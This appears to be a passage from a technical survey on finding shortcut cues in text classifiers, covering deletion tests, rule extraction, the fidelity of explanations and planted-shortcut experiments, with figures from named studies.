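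Each article comes with a subject field, and the real and fake articles have no subjects in common, so a classifier given only this field got every label right. The string "(Reuters)" was almost as good a cue, appearing in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. On those figures, a rule list that labels an article real if it contains "(Reuters)" and fake otherwise would be 99.6% accurate. In an ordinary test set, 19% of the articles occurred word for word in the training set.

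Removing these flaws hardly changed the result. Without the subject field, a logistic regression had an F1 of 0.9935. Removing the agency's name and the duplicates as well brought it down only to 0.9814. Verma then deleted the words with the largest weights, along with every word pair that contained them:

| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.981 |
| Top 100 | 0.960 |
| Top 1,000 | 0.926 |

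The deleted words included "said", "video", "featured", "getty" and the days of the week. They reflect how a news agency or website presents its articles, not whether a report is true. The rest of the vocabulary evidently carries much the same information, so removing a short list of words would not fix the dataset. Headlines alone gave an F1 of 0.927, and 543 training articles were enough for 0.933.

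A small drop in accuracy after deleting a feature can mean that the feature was unimportant or that other features replaced it. It helps to try deleting the feature only from the test texts, which shows how much a trained model depends on it, and also before training, which shows how well a new model can do without it.

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) used 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Researchers who try to predict court outcomes usually have to work from published judgments, and a judge who writes up a case after deciding it may give away the result. The classifiers in the study read a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, then predicted whether the claimant won, lost or got some other outcome. One of the best was a linear classifier on 5,000 three-word phrases. Its macro-F1, the average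 of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, was 62.27 out of 100. Legal experts with the same information scored about 51.

Human annotators judged that 289 of the 1,128 test claims contained language that revealed the outcome. Nearly all the standard classifiers did better on these claims than on the rest. The exception used single words, so it probably missed revealing phrases such as "judgment for claimant".

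Watson and colleagues also had a language model go through the 5,000 phrases, and it flagged 200 as revealing the outcome, including "claimant failed to". They then compared four versions of the phrase classifier:

| Phrases available | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| All in training, flagged phrases removed from the test | 60.85 |
| Flagged phrases removed before training | 61.62 |

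A model that uses only the flagged phrases scores close to the full model, but a model without them does almost as well. Watson and colleagues conclude that classifiers rely on the giveaways but can use genuine legal information when the giveaways are removed. The fake-news results suggest another explanation, that the other 4,800 phrases contain giveaways the language model missed.

The flags are also doubtful. A law professor and a doctoral candidate checked 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them, while the language model agreed with the professor on only 53%. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a common kind of claim about wages, and anyone would know the kind of claim before the hearing. If many flagged phrases are like this, the 56.07 overstates the effect of the leaks.

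### Changing the source of the data

Deleting features can test only those that someone thought to delete. Testing on texts from a different source can expose unknown shortcuts too, but it doesn't identify them.

Verma trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. For example, the real articles were about politics in training and world news in the test. The F1 of the best linear classifier fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Much of this drop came from a change in the mix of labels, since fake articles made up 46% of the original test set and 12% of the new one. With a larger share of real articles, the same false-alarm rate produces more false alarms for every fake article found, which lowers F1. With the original mix restored, F1 was 0.943. The classifier still did worse than before, wrongly flagging about 5.5% of real articles, up from 0.6%.

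Splitting the articles by date barely reduced accuracy, probably because publishers kept the same style throughout the period. Testing on new texts reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut no longer predicts the correct label in those texts.

Verma's hardest test used LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. The AUC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, and every classifier was less accurate than one that labelled everything real. Some of this failure may come from the difference in length, since the statements averaged 18 words and the articles averaged 415.

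An analyst who has many datasets can leave each one out of training in turn and test on it. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to get a language model to ignore its safety rules, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. The classifier was a logistic regression, but its inputs were a language model's internal activations on each prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, its AUC was 0.996 in an ordinary test, where every dataset contributed to both training and testing, and 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset the classifier had never seen.

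Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could infer a prompt's label from any sign that it came from one of these datasets. This can't fully explain the gaps in accuracy, because some datasets containing both kinds of prompt also showed large gaps. On one where half the prompts were malicious, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

Fomin also looked for individual features that depended on particular datasets. If feature j has weight wⱼ when the classifier trains on everything, and weight wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when it trains without dataset i, the feature's retention is

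rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ ).

Suppose film reviews come from several websites, and only one of them prints numeric scores. A score might have a weight of 2.0 in a model trained on all the reviews and 0.2 in one trained without that site. Its retention, the second weight divided by the first, is then 0.1. A feature that predicts the label equally well on every site has a retention near 1.

For this analysis, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal state as many features, few of which are active at once. These features are harder to interpret than words because people have to work out what each one means from the texts that activate it most. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5. On Gemma-3-27B, the figure was 44%. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gave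 14%, and a cut-off of 0.7 gave 56%.

Measuring retention can reveal shortcuts that a simple count would miss. Six of the 14 features were much more common in malicious prompts than in harmless ones, so they looked like good evidence, but they lost most of their weight when one dataset was left out. However, removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points. As with the fake news, other features could take their place. Fomin does not claim that the 14 features caused the gap.

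### Weights or rules

*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) introduces LeaPR, a method in which a language model writes features as short programs and decision trees combine them. In one experiment on texts by people and by AI systems, the best LeaPR model had an F1 of 98.8 out of 100, compared with 99.0 for Ghostbuster, a detector that uses neural networks.

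A person can read each program, but not the whole model, which is a vote among 500 trees up to 50 levels deep. Poesia and Sampaio therefore ranked the features by their SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it. Two of the top three were the share of quotation marks that are curly and the share of characters inside parentheses. Human texts mostly used either all curly or all straight quotation marks, perhaps because of the writers' software settings, while AI-written texts often mixed the two. The ranking shows that the model used this cue, but measuring how much of its F1 depended on it would take a deletion test.

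None of these audits fitted a rule list:

| Study | Readable features | How the model combines them |
|---|---|---|
| Niven and Kao | Single words and word pairs | One at a time, like single rules |
| TurnTrout | Relations between the answers | Decision tree |
| Namjoo and colleagues | Six surface features | Weights |
| Verma | Words and word pairs | Weights |
| Watson and colleagues | Three-word phrases | Weights |
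| Fomin | Features of a language model's internal state | Weights |
| Poesia and Sampaio | Short programs | Vote of 500 decision trees |

Rules would have suited some of the findings better than a linear classifier. A linear classifier can't separate human from AI-written texts with a single weight on the share of curly quotation marks, because the human texts lie at both ends of the scale. The rule "if the text contains both curly and straight quotation marks, label it AI-written" captures the pattern. A rule learner can also combine features by itself, whereas a linear classifier needs someone to supply each combination as a feature, as Watson and colleagues did with their phrases.

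Each rule also has an explicit coverage and precision, which a weight doesn't provide. In TruthfulQA, the rule "if the answer opens with a negation, label it true" covers about 15.5% of answers with a precision of about 81%, so an auditor can see that the cue is reliable but fairly rare. A list with only this rule and the default "false" would be about 60% accurate, well below the 68.9% achieved with the six weighted features.

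Weights do better than rules when a dataset contains many weak cues. Suppose 15 independent cues each point to the right label 60% of the time. A majority vote, which is a sum with equal weights, is right 79% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that follows one cue. Expressing that vote as rules would take 6,435 of them, one for each combination of eight cues. The fake-news collection has many weak cues like these once the agency's name is removed. A short rule list fitted to it might score poorly and give the false impression that the shortcuts had been removed too.

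### What a particular black box does

An audit shows which shortcuts a classifier could exploit, but a black box trained on the same data may have learned something better. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this possibility on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs like those in MNLI, where the task is to compare the two sentences. RoBERTa models got 70% right when given only the second sentence and 91% when given both.

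The researchers then picked pairs that a simple model, or a model that saw only the second sentence, could already classify, and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the first sentence would get all of these wrong. RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 SNLI pairs right, while a simple bag-of-words model that saw both sentences got 16%. RoBERTa did poorly on one of the six label changes, getting 42% right when the label went from "neutral" to "entailment". Srikanth and Rudinger call audits that hide part of the input "agnostic warning signs", because they show that a model might be ignoring the rest but cannot prove that it is.

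In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) tested how much models rely on only part of an input, using ten datasets and four kinds of task. They replaced one part of an input with the matching part of a random other example, which should nearly always change the correct answer to something like "neutral", and counted how often the model's prediction changed. Reliance on the remaining part depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3's predictions changed less often when its prompt contained more worked examples, although its accuracy on the ordinary test went up.

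Classifiers trained on the same data can rely on different cues, as BERT and RoBERTa did on MNLI. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA, each a logistic regression on a different language model's representation of the answers. They tested these on 131 new questions with the surface cues reversed, so that the false answer had the negation, the hedging and the extra length. The classifier with only the six surface features got every question wrong. Five of the nine scored below 50%. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 27% on the reversed questions and 63% on ordinary new ones, while one built on a Gemma model scored 63% and 64%. The audit's warning applied equally to all nine classifiers but was correct for only some of them.

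To check that the surface cues in the training data were responsible, Namjoo and colleagues used the weights of their six-feature classifier to clean the dataset. They removed the pair of answers that most reinforced the pattern, refitted the classifier, and repeated this until its AUC was at most 0.53. They then restored any pairs that didn't push the AUC back above 0.53, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. Training on the cleaned pairs raised the Llama classifier's score on the reversed questions from 27% to 45%, whereas training on random subsets of the same size gave an average of 24%. Five of the nine classifiers improved by a statistically significant amount.

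A black box can also depend on a dataset's quirks more than the simple model does. Verma trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the same fake-news articles. It beat the linear classifier on the ordinary test, with an F1 of 0.9993. On the new subjects, with the label mix held constant, its F1 was 0.689, compared with 0.943 for the linear classifier. Validation didn't reveal this drop. DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995 on the validation articles, which came from the same subjects as the training data. The result covers only one network and doesn't show which features DistilBERT used.

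The objection therefore limits what an audit can show about a particular black box, but it doesn't make a high score better evidence. A black box's margin over the simple model is more informative. On SNLI, the gap between 70% and 91% means that RoBERTa got at least 21% of all test pairs right with both sentences but wrong with only the second. Even that margin could partly come from cues too subtle for the simple model. Niven and Kao found that BERT relied on "not" less than two simpler networks did, apparently because it had learned when other cues were more useful.

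## How can rules describe what a black-box classifier does?

Rules that describe a black-box classifier should have high fidelity, meaning that they match its labels even when those labels are wrong. If a network labels a scathing review positive because the review contains "9/10", the rules should also label it positive. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) points out that rule extraction can also be used to make the simple model more accurate, and then accuracy matters more than fidelity.

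Changing the target sometimes makes little difference. Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, fitted rules on 30 tabular datasets, once to the correct labels and once to a black box's predictions. They measured how well the rules agreed with the black box using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

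where p is the share of cases on which the two models agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If a network and a rule list each label half the reviews positive and agree on 92% of them, κ is (0.92 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.84. For support vector machines, an older type of classifier, fitting the rules to the predictions raised κ on test data from 0.76 to 0.83. For random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, κ was 0.84 with the correct labels and 0.83 with the predictions. The random forests had probably reproduced their training labels almost perfectly, so the two targets hardly differed. An analyst can avoid this problem by collecting predictions on texts that the black box did not train on, where it makes more mistakes.

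### Explaining one prediction

Some methods describe a single prediction instead of the whole model. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) look for an "anchor", a few words for which changing the rest of the text almost never changes the prediction. A neural network classified "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor was "not" and "bad". In another sentence, "not" and "good" anchored a negative prediction. A method that gives each word one weight would have to treat "not" as either positive or negative, and a reader might wrongly apply that weight to other sentences.

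The search for an anchor works as follows:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every text.
2. Make candidate rules by adding one word from the text.
3. For each candidate, generate variants of the text that keep the rule's words. Replace other words with random ones of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings.
4. Run the black box on the variants and estimate how often it repeats its original prediction.
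5. Extend the ten best candidates by another word, and continue. Of the rules that pass the test below, return the one that applies to the most variants.

If A is the rule, x the original text, z a variant and f the black box, the test is

P( f(z) = f(x) | A applies to z ) ≥ 0.95.

Ribeiro and colleagues call this probability precision, but it is a kind of fidelity because it measures agreement with the black box. They also define coverage unusually, as the share of generated variants to which the rule applies, not the share of real texts. The algorithm keeps generating variants until there is strong evidence that a rule is precise enough. That evidence comes only from variants made in this way, so an anchor could still fail on texts that people write.

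In a study with 26 students, people predicted models' outputs more accurately with anchors than with LIME, an earlier method that gives each feature a weight, but they attempted fewer predictions. The models dealt with income, reoffending and questions about pictures rather than text classification, and the students could answer "I don't know". After seeing one anchor, they attempted 25% to 43% of cases and were right in 93% to 100% of those. After seeing one LIME explanation, they attempted 54% to 89% and were right in 58% to 98% of those.

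One anchor describes little of the model's overall behavior. If a prediction is close to flipping, its anchor may have to include almost every feature of the input, which makes it nearly useless. To cover more of the model's behavior, Ribeiro and colleagues select a set of anchors that together apply to as many cases as possible. On the reoffending data, the average anchor covered about 5% of test cases, and ten selected anchors covered about half.

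### DISCO

Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, considered Anchors too slow to run on a whole training set. DISCO instead searches for word sequences that push a classifier towards the same label wherever they occur:

1. Run the trained classifier on its training texts and record its predictions.
2. Find all the frequent word sequences. For full-length film reviews, these had to be four to ten words long and occur at least 20 times.
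3. Measure how strongly each sequence is associated with a predicted label, and discard the weak associations.
4. Put each remaining sequence into other contexts, and keep it if the classifier still tends to predict the same label.

Step 3 uses normalised pointwise mutual information. For a sequence s and a predicted label y, this is

NPMI = ln( P(y|s) / P(y) ) / ( −ln P(s, y) ).

NPMI is 0 if a sequence and a predicted label are independent and 1 if they always occur together. In the invented collection of 1,000 reviews, the network labels 196 of the 200 high-score reviews positive. If it labels 500 reviews positive overall, and we treat the high score as a sequence, the NPMI is ln(0.98/0.5) / (−ln 0.196) = 0.41. A phrase that occurs in only 20 reviews gets 0.18, even if the network labels all 20 positive. The measure therefore gives common cues higher scores and can miss a rare shortcut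 that always leads to the same label.

Step 4 is the causality check. A review that contains "one of the best" probably praises the film elsewhere too, so the classifier may be responding to the rest of the review. To test the sequence separately, Zhang and colleagues combine it with neutral contexts, for which the classifier gives each label a probability close to 0.5. The sequence passes if the average probability of its label across the combined texts is above 0.7. In an example from the paper, all the book reviews in the training data are positive and all the film reviews are negative. If the classifier still predicts "positive" for texts such as "this book is on the table", "this book" is a shortcut.

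The experiments used four datasets and three networks: BERT, a variant called SBERT, and an LSTM, an older type of text network. The table shows how many sequences were left after each step for BERT.

| Dataset | Task | Frequent | Associated with a label | Passed the causality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | Sentiment of film reviews | 350 | 228 | 154 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of single sentences | 125 | 67 | 17 |
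| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a passage correct? | 547 | 130 | 127 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | Is this document relevant to a claim about the climate? | 272 | 79 | 77 |

The causality check removed three quarters of the candidates on SST-2, but fewer than 3% on MultiRC and CLIMATE-FEVER. Nearly all the associations in those two datasets may have been causal, or the check may have been too easy to pass. Many of the combined texts were ungrammatical, such as one that begins "but n't most part he makes sure". A classifier may behave differently on such texts than on ordinary ones.

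Some of the surviving rules are clearly bad reasons for a prediction. BERT predicted "negative" for reviews containing "because he's", and SBERT predicted "positive" for sentences containing "this film". However, DISCO doesn't separate these from reasonable cues. Zhang and colleagues call any sequence that drives the prediction a shortcut, such as their example "the best movie". They leave people to decide which rules are a problem.

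Zhang and colleagues did not compare DISCO with any other method for extracting rules, because they thought none was comparable. Instead, they scored from 0 to 1 how well its rules matched the words that two explanation methods, LIME and ExPred, marked as important. DISCO scored between 0.70 and 0.91 with its causality check and between 0.68 and 0.92 without it. Adding the check never raised a score by more than 0.045. These results give little reason to think the check improves the rules, although LIME and ExPred are themselves imperfect standards.

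They also tested whether DISCO could find planted shortcuts. They added phrases such as "one two three four" to 20% or 80% of the training texts, and put 60% or 90% of each phrase's occurrences in texts with the same label. At 80% and 90%, DISCO found the planted phrases on every dataset except SST-2. A strong link to one label helped more than a high frequency. Still, few real shortcuts are as obvious as a phrase that occurs in most of the training texts.

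It is also unclear how much the classifiers relied on the planted phrases. The paper's abstract reports an 18.8% drop in performance, but its results section describes the effect on the test set as minimal. The test texts did not contain the phrases, so they were a poor measure of this reliance. Adding the phrases to test texts with the opposite label would have been more informative.

Finally, four machine-learning developers judged whether each rule found in the unaltered data was a wrong reason for a prediction. They agreed completely about MultiRC, where some rules consisted of little more than punctuation. For the LSTM on SST-2, they agreed no more often than chance. The rules there were very short, such as "n't" for "negative", which, like "not", is a relevant but insufficient cue. The study did not test whether the rules helped the developers predict the classifier's behaviour or improve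 the classifier.

### Grading shortcuts on other data

A cue that always triggers the same label does no harm if the label is nearly always right. Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, therefore check how a classifier performs when the cue occurs in a second dataset. They describe each cue as a pattern that links a trigger (one or more words) to a label. To extract a pattern from a text, they mask the words one at a time, starting with the least important, until the prediction flips. The words still visible just before the flip become the trigger. For one sentence, the trigger was "don't" and "like", and the label was "negative".

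They then compute three figures for each pattern:

- Generality is the share of texts with the trigger in the second dataset that the classifier gives the pattern's label.
- Original accuracy is how often that label is correct in the first dataset, among texts that contain the trigger and get the label.
- The change in F1 is the classifier's F1 on texts with the trigger in the second dataset, minus its F1 on that whole dataset.

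A pattern counts as a shortcut if its generality is above 50%, its original accuracy is above 70%, and F1 is more than 5 points lower on texts with the trigger. Haraguchi and colleagues applied this test to two RoBERTa classifiers. One was trained on the sentence pairs in MNLI and tested on ANLI, a similar collection designed to be harder. The other was trained on the sentiment of tweets and tested on Amazon reviews.

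| Trigger | Label | Generality | Original accuracy | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" in the second sentence | Contradiction | 80.3% | 99.3% | −9.0 |
| "not" in the second sentence | Contradiction | 55.0% | 94.5% | −55.6 |
| "soon" in the second sentence | Neutral | 64.1% | 100.0% | −6.5 |
| "worst" | Negative | 97.5% | 81.7% | −25.4 |
| "Excellent" | Positive | 96.2% | 100.0% | −7.2 |

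Earlier studies had found that negation predicts contradiction in MNLI, but the finding about "soon" was new. An analyst looking only for suspicious words might have missed it.

Haraguchi and colleagues measure severity by generality, but the change in F1 seems a better guide to harm. The classifier responds to "never" more consistently than to "not", yet its F1 falls six times as far on texts with "not". Even a large fall doesn't prove that the trigger caused the errors, because texts that contain it may be harder for other reasons. For example, Amazon reviews with a neutral label often mix praise and complaints, so strong sentiment words can occur in reviews that are hard to classify anyway. Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether the patterns matched the classifier's actual reasoning.

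### Rules for confident predictions

Classifiers usually output a probability, and a cut-off, often 50%, turns it into a label. Rules fitted to the labels treat a 51% prediction the same as a 99% one. Yao, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Confident Black-Box Predictions*, instead rank the N inputs by their predicted probability of a positive label, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. They then search for rules that cover many of the inputs with the highest probabilities. Every rule predicts "positive", and their "rule list" is unordered, so an input satisfies it if any rule applies.

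They judge a list by two figures. Its support is the share of inputs that satisfy it, which is the same as coverage. Its average black-box ranking, or ABBR, is

ABBR = (average rank of the inputs that satisfy the list) / N.

In the paper's example, five of 20 inputs satisfy the list, so the support is 25%. Their ranks are 14, 15, 16, 18 and 20, which average 16.6, so the ABBR is 16.6/20 = 0.83. The five highest-ranked inputs would give an ABBR of 0.90, and five random inputs would average about 0.5.

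Yao and colleagues prove that ABBR is also the average of the list's fidelity over every possible cut-off. If the top ten inputs count as positive, the black box labels all five covered inputs positive, for a fidelity of 100%. If the top five count as positive, it labels only three of them positive (ranks 16, 18 and 20), for a fidelity of 60%. Averaging over all 20 cut-offs gives 0.83.

The user chooses the support, the number of rules and the maximum number of conditions in each rule. The search then has four steps:

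1. Collect candidate rules. For rules with two conditions, a program tries every combination. For longer ones, it trains 50 decision trees to predict an input's rank and turns each path through a tree into a rule.
2. Discard a rule if another one has higher support and an ABBR more than 10% higher.
3. Start with the candidates that have the highest ABBR.
4. Swap a random rule in the list for a random candidate, and repeat this 500 times. Keep every swap that raises the ABBR, and occasionally keep one that lowers it, but less often as the search goes on.

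Keeping some bad swaps helps the search escape from a list that no single swap can improve.

The same search can build a checklist, which an input satisfies if it meets at least a given number of conditions. For film reviews, a checklist might require at least two of the following: a high score, a praise word and an exclamation mark. Checklists are compact, since "at least five of these seven conditions" replaces 21 separate rules. But every condition counts equally, even if one matters far more than the rest.

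Yao and colleagues tested the method on six tabular datasets about income, diabetes, loan defaults, reoffending, schizophrenia and hospital readmissions. None contained text, and the black box was always a random forest. At 10% or 20% support, the best rule lists achieved on average 92.6% of the possible improvement over a random selection, and the best checklists achieved 92.3%. At 10% support, 92.6% corresponds to an ABBR of about 0.92, out of a maximum of 0.95. These lists had up to five rules with up to four conditions each.

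Adding conditions to a rule tends to raise its ABBR but lower its support. On the diabetes data, the best two-condition rule, heart disease and high cholesterol, had an ABBR of 0.902 and covered 7% of people. The best four-condition rule had an ABBR of 0.964 but covered only 3%.

To find out whether the ranking helped, Yao and colleagues also built lists from rules that agreed perfectly with the black box's labels at a cut-off of 50%. These lists had a lower ABBR on all six datasets, by about 0.02 to 0.05 on five of them and by 0.24 on the income data.

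Applying the method to text would require yes/no features, and a text collection has far more possible features than the 54 columns in the widest of the six tables. If the method worked on text, it could show whether surface features are enough to identify the texts on which a classifier is most confident. But a high ABBR does not show that the confident predictions are correct, and bounding the error rate would require true labels.

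A high ABBR also says nothing about the inputs that no rule covers, which may include many equally confident predictions. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, address this with a method called SNRE. It searches for a region A of inputs and a range B of outputs such that inputs in A nearly always lead to outputs in B, and other inputs rarely do. The score of a pair is

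P( f(x) in B | x in A ) × P( f(x) not in B | x not in A ).

For example, A could be the 200 high-score reviews and B the label "positive". The network labels 196 of the 200 positive, so the first factor is 0.98. It labels 496 of the other 800 reviews negative, so the second factor is 0.62. The score is 0.98 × 0.62 ≈ 0.61. A high review score is therefore almost sufficient for a positive prediction but far from necessary.

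On four tabular datasets, SNRE scored between 0.75 and 0.99, higher than all 17 methods it was compared with. It may have had an advantage because it learned its own range of outputs, while the other methods had to use a fixed one. Its regions are also harder to read than rules, because a quadratic equation in several features defines each boundary.

### The fidelity objection

A rule can have high fidelity and still be wrong about what the black box does. One reason is that fidelity is an average over all the texts a rule covers, and the black box may label some of them differently. In the invented collection, the rule "high score: positive" has a fidelity of 98% on the high-score reviews. Suppose the network labels all 190 positive reviews correctly and gets six of the ten negative ones wrong. A person who trusted the rule would expect the network to get all ten wrong, so the rule's fidelity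 on those reviews is only 60%. They are the only high-score reviews in which the score conflicts with the prose, which makes them the best evidence of whether the network relies on the score.

Even perfect fidelity doesn't show that a rule uses the same features as the black box. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features that always have the same value. If the black box uses one and the explanation uses the other, their predictions agree on every input. Similarly, if a website printed the word "rating" above every score, a rule about scores could perfectly describe the predictions of a network that had learned to respond to "rating" and ignore the numbers.

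Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that a high-fidelity explanation can mislead people. They built a model that used race and gender to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or reoffend. The model was a set of readable rules, so they could show it to some participants and only an explanation of it to others. One explanation, with a fidelity of 98.2%, left out race and gender and instead used prior imprisonment and missed court dates, neither of which the model used. The participants were 41 law students, split at random into four groups. Only 9.1% of those who saw the model itself would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw this explanation, even though the instructions had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The difference is too large to dismiss, although each group had only about ten people.

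That explanation was designed to deceive, but Kozielski and colleagues found a similar mismatch in rules that were not. They compared the features in each rule with an equal number of the black box's most important features. They scored the overlap by dividing the number of shared features by the total number of distinct features in the two sets, so identical sets would score 1. The rules and the black boxes usually gave the same answer (κ was 0.82 or 0.83 on test data), but apparently for different reasons, since the average overlap was only 0.18 to 0.25.

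Kozielski and colleagues then changed their algorithm to build each rule by first considering conditions on the black box's most important feature, then allowing the second most important, and so on. This raised the overlap to between 0.68 and 0.76. Agreement with the black box fell slightly when they ranked the features separately for each prediction, and noticeably when they used a single ranking for the whole model. The approach depends on the ranking being right, and methods for ranking features can also go wrong when features are correlated.

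Reporting fidelity for each rule separately, as *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* does, reduces the problem with averages. That would not be enough in the film-review example, because the 98% is already the figure for a single rule. Splitting the reviews it covers by their true label would expose the problem, since fidelity is 100% on the positive reviews and 60% on the negative ones. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) start with an explanation of one example and search for the largest box around that example in which the explanation still meets a chosen standard, such as a minimum fidelity, with high probability. This tells people where they can reuse the explanation. A box suits numerical features such as age better than the presence or absence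 of words.

Letting people query the model may also help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six more participants a tool that could show, for example, how the bail model's predictions differed by race. Only one trusted the model. This is close to the result for people who saw the model itself, but six people are too few to establish much.

The most direct way to handle correlated features is to change one and leave the rest alone. Sani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, aim to separate features that influence a model's predictions from those only associated with them. DISCO's causality check has the same purpose. If a network responded to the word "rating" and not to the number below it, adding "9/10" to a neutral review should have little effect on the prediction, and the rule about scores would fail the check. The check's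 weakness is that it creates artificial text, so a convincing test needs edits that leave the review readable and its correct label unchanged.

None of these replies guarantees that a rule will match the black box on a new text. The problem disappears only when the rules themselves classify the text, as they do in part of a partitioned model.

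## How can one test whether a classifier relies on a suspected shortcut?

Researchers use two kinds of experiment. To test a detection method, they plant a shortcut in the training data, so that they know what the classifier relies on, and check whether the method finds it. To test a classifier trained on ordinary data, they edit the suspected feature out of real texts and record how the predictions change.

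### Planting a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts to compare highlighting methods, which score each word of a text by how much it contributed to the prediction. These methods often disagree. In one sentence about a film, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score and another gave it the lowest, and nobody could tell which was right without knowing what the classifier had relied on.

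Their protocol has five steps:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut, and nonsense words that never occur in the original data.
2. Copy some training texts, insert the words at random places and give each copy the label that the shortcut dictates. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another of the same type on the original.
4. Check that the first classifier has learned the shortcut.
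5. Run each highlighting method on texts that contain the shortcut, and measure what share of the top-scoring words belong to it.

They planted three kinds of shortcut. With a single-word shortcut, one nonsense word always means "positive" and another always means "negative". With a word in context, those words determine the label only if a third nonsense word is also present. With an ordered pair, both words occur and their order determines the label. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which gets the label assigned to sentences where "zeroa" comes before "onea". With "zeroa" alone, the sentence keeps its original label. Numeric ratings are similar, since a classifier can infer little from "3" unless "out of 10" follows it.

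Nonsense words matter in these tests because a pretrained network already associates ordinary words with labels. Even invented clinical notes contain words whose medical associations the network has learned, so *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) includes 86 test cases with a hidden rule.

For the check in step 4, every text in the test sets contained the shortcut. Classifiers trained on the enlarged datasets labeled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, while those trained on the original data got 50%, so nothing else in the texts predicted the labels. The planted shortcuts lowered average accuracy on ordinary test texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, so an ordinary test would have missed them.

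### How far highlighting methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues compared four families of methods on BERT and on an LSTM. The first scores a word by the length of its gradient vector, which measures how much the output would change if the numbers representing the word changed slightly. The second multiplies the gradient by the word's representation. Integrated gradients, the third, averages the gradient along a path from a blank text to the real one. The fourth, LIME, repeatedly hides random words and fits one weight per word to the resulting predictions.

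The table shows the share of top-scoring words that belonged to the shortcut in SST-2, the collection of single sentences from film reviews. Integrated gradients started from placeholder words here, and LIME used 3,000 altered texts.

| Method | BERT, single word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
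| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The best method for one network was the worst for the other. Small differences in settings also affected the results. On BERT, the length of the gradient scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, but the average of the gradient's components scored only between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used averages, found only 12% to 13% of their own planted words.

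Even a perfect highlight of an ordered-pair shortcut marks "zeroa" and "onea" without showing that their order matters, which a rule could specify. A reader also has to notice the pattern across many highlighted texts. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) automates that step by grouping texts with similar highlights. When the highlights were based on gradient length, one group contained all 227 texts with the planted shortcut and no others. A version based on word statistics put 226 of them in one group, but they made up only 22% of it.

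### Rare and imperfect shortcuts

A planted word that appears in a sixth of the training texts and is never wrong is an easy target. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted something closer to a real shortcut. They shortened IMDB film reviews to two sentences and replaced some actors' names, so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. These names occurred in just 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. The researchers then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify the reviews, and swapped names in the test reviews:

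| Actor in the test review | Positive reviews classified correctly | Negative reviews classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original actor | 84.1% | 69.9% |
| Actor from positive reviews | 96.8% | 33.4% |
| Actor from negative reviews | 54.3% | 87.4% |

When the actor's name contradicted the review, accuracy fell by 33 points on average. With the names in 1% of training reviews, GPT-2 got nearly all such reviews wrong. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when the names were in only 0.1% of training reviews and a fifth of each actor's reviews had the opposite label.

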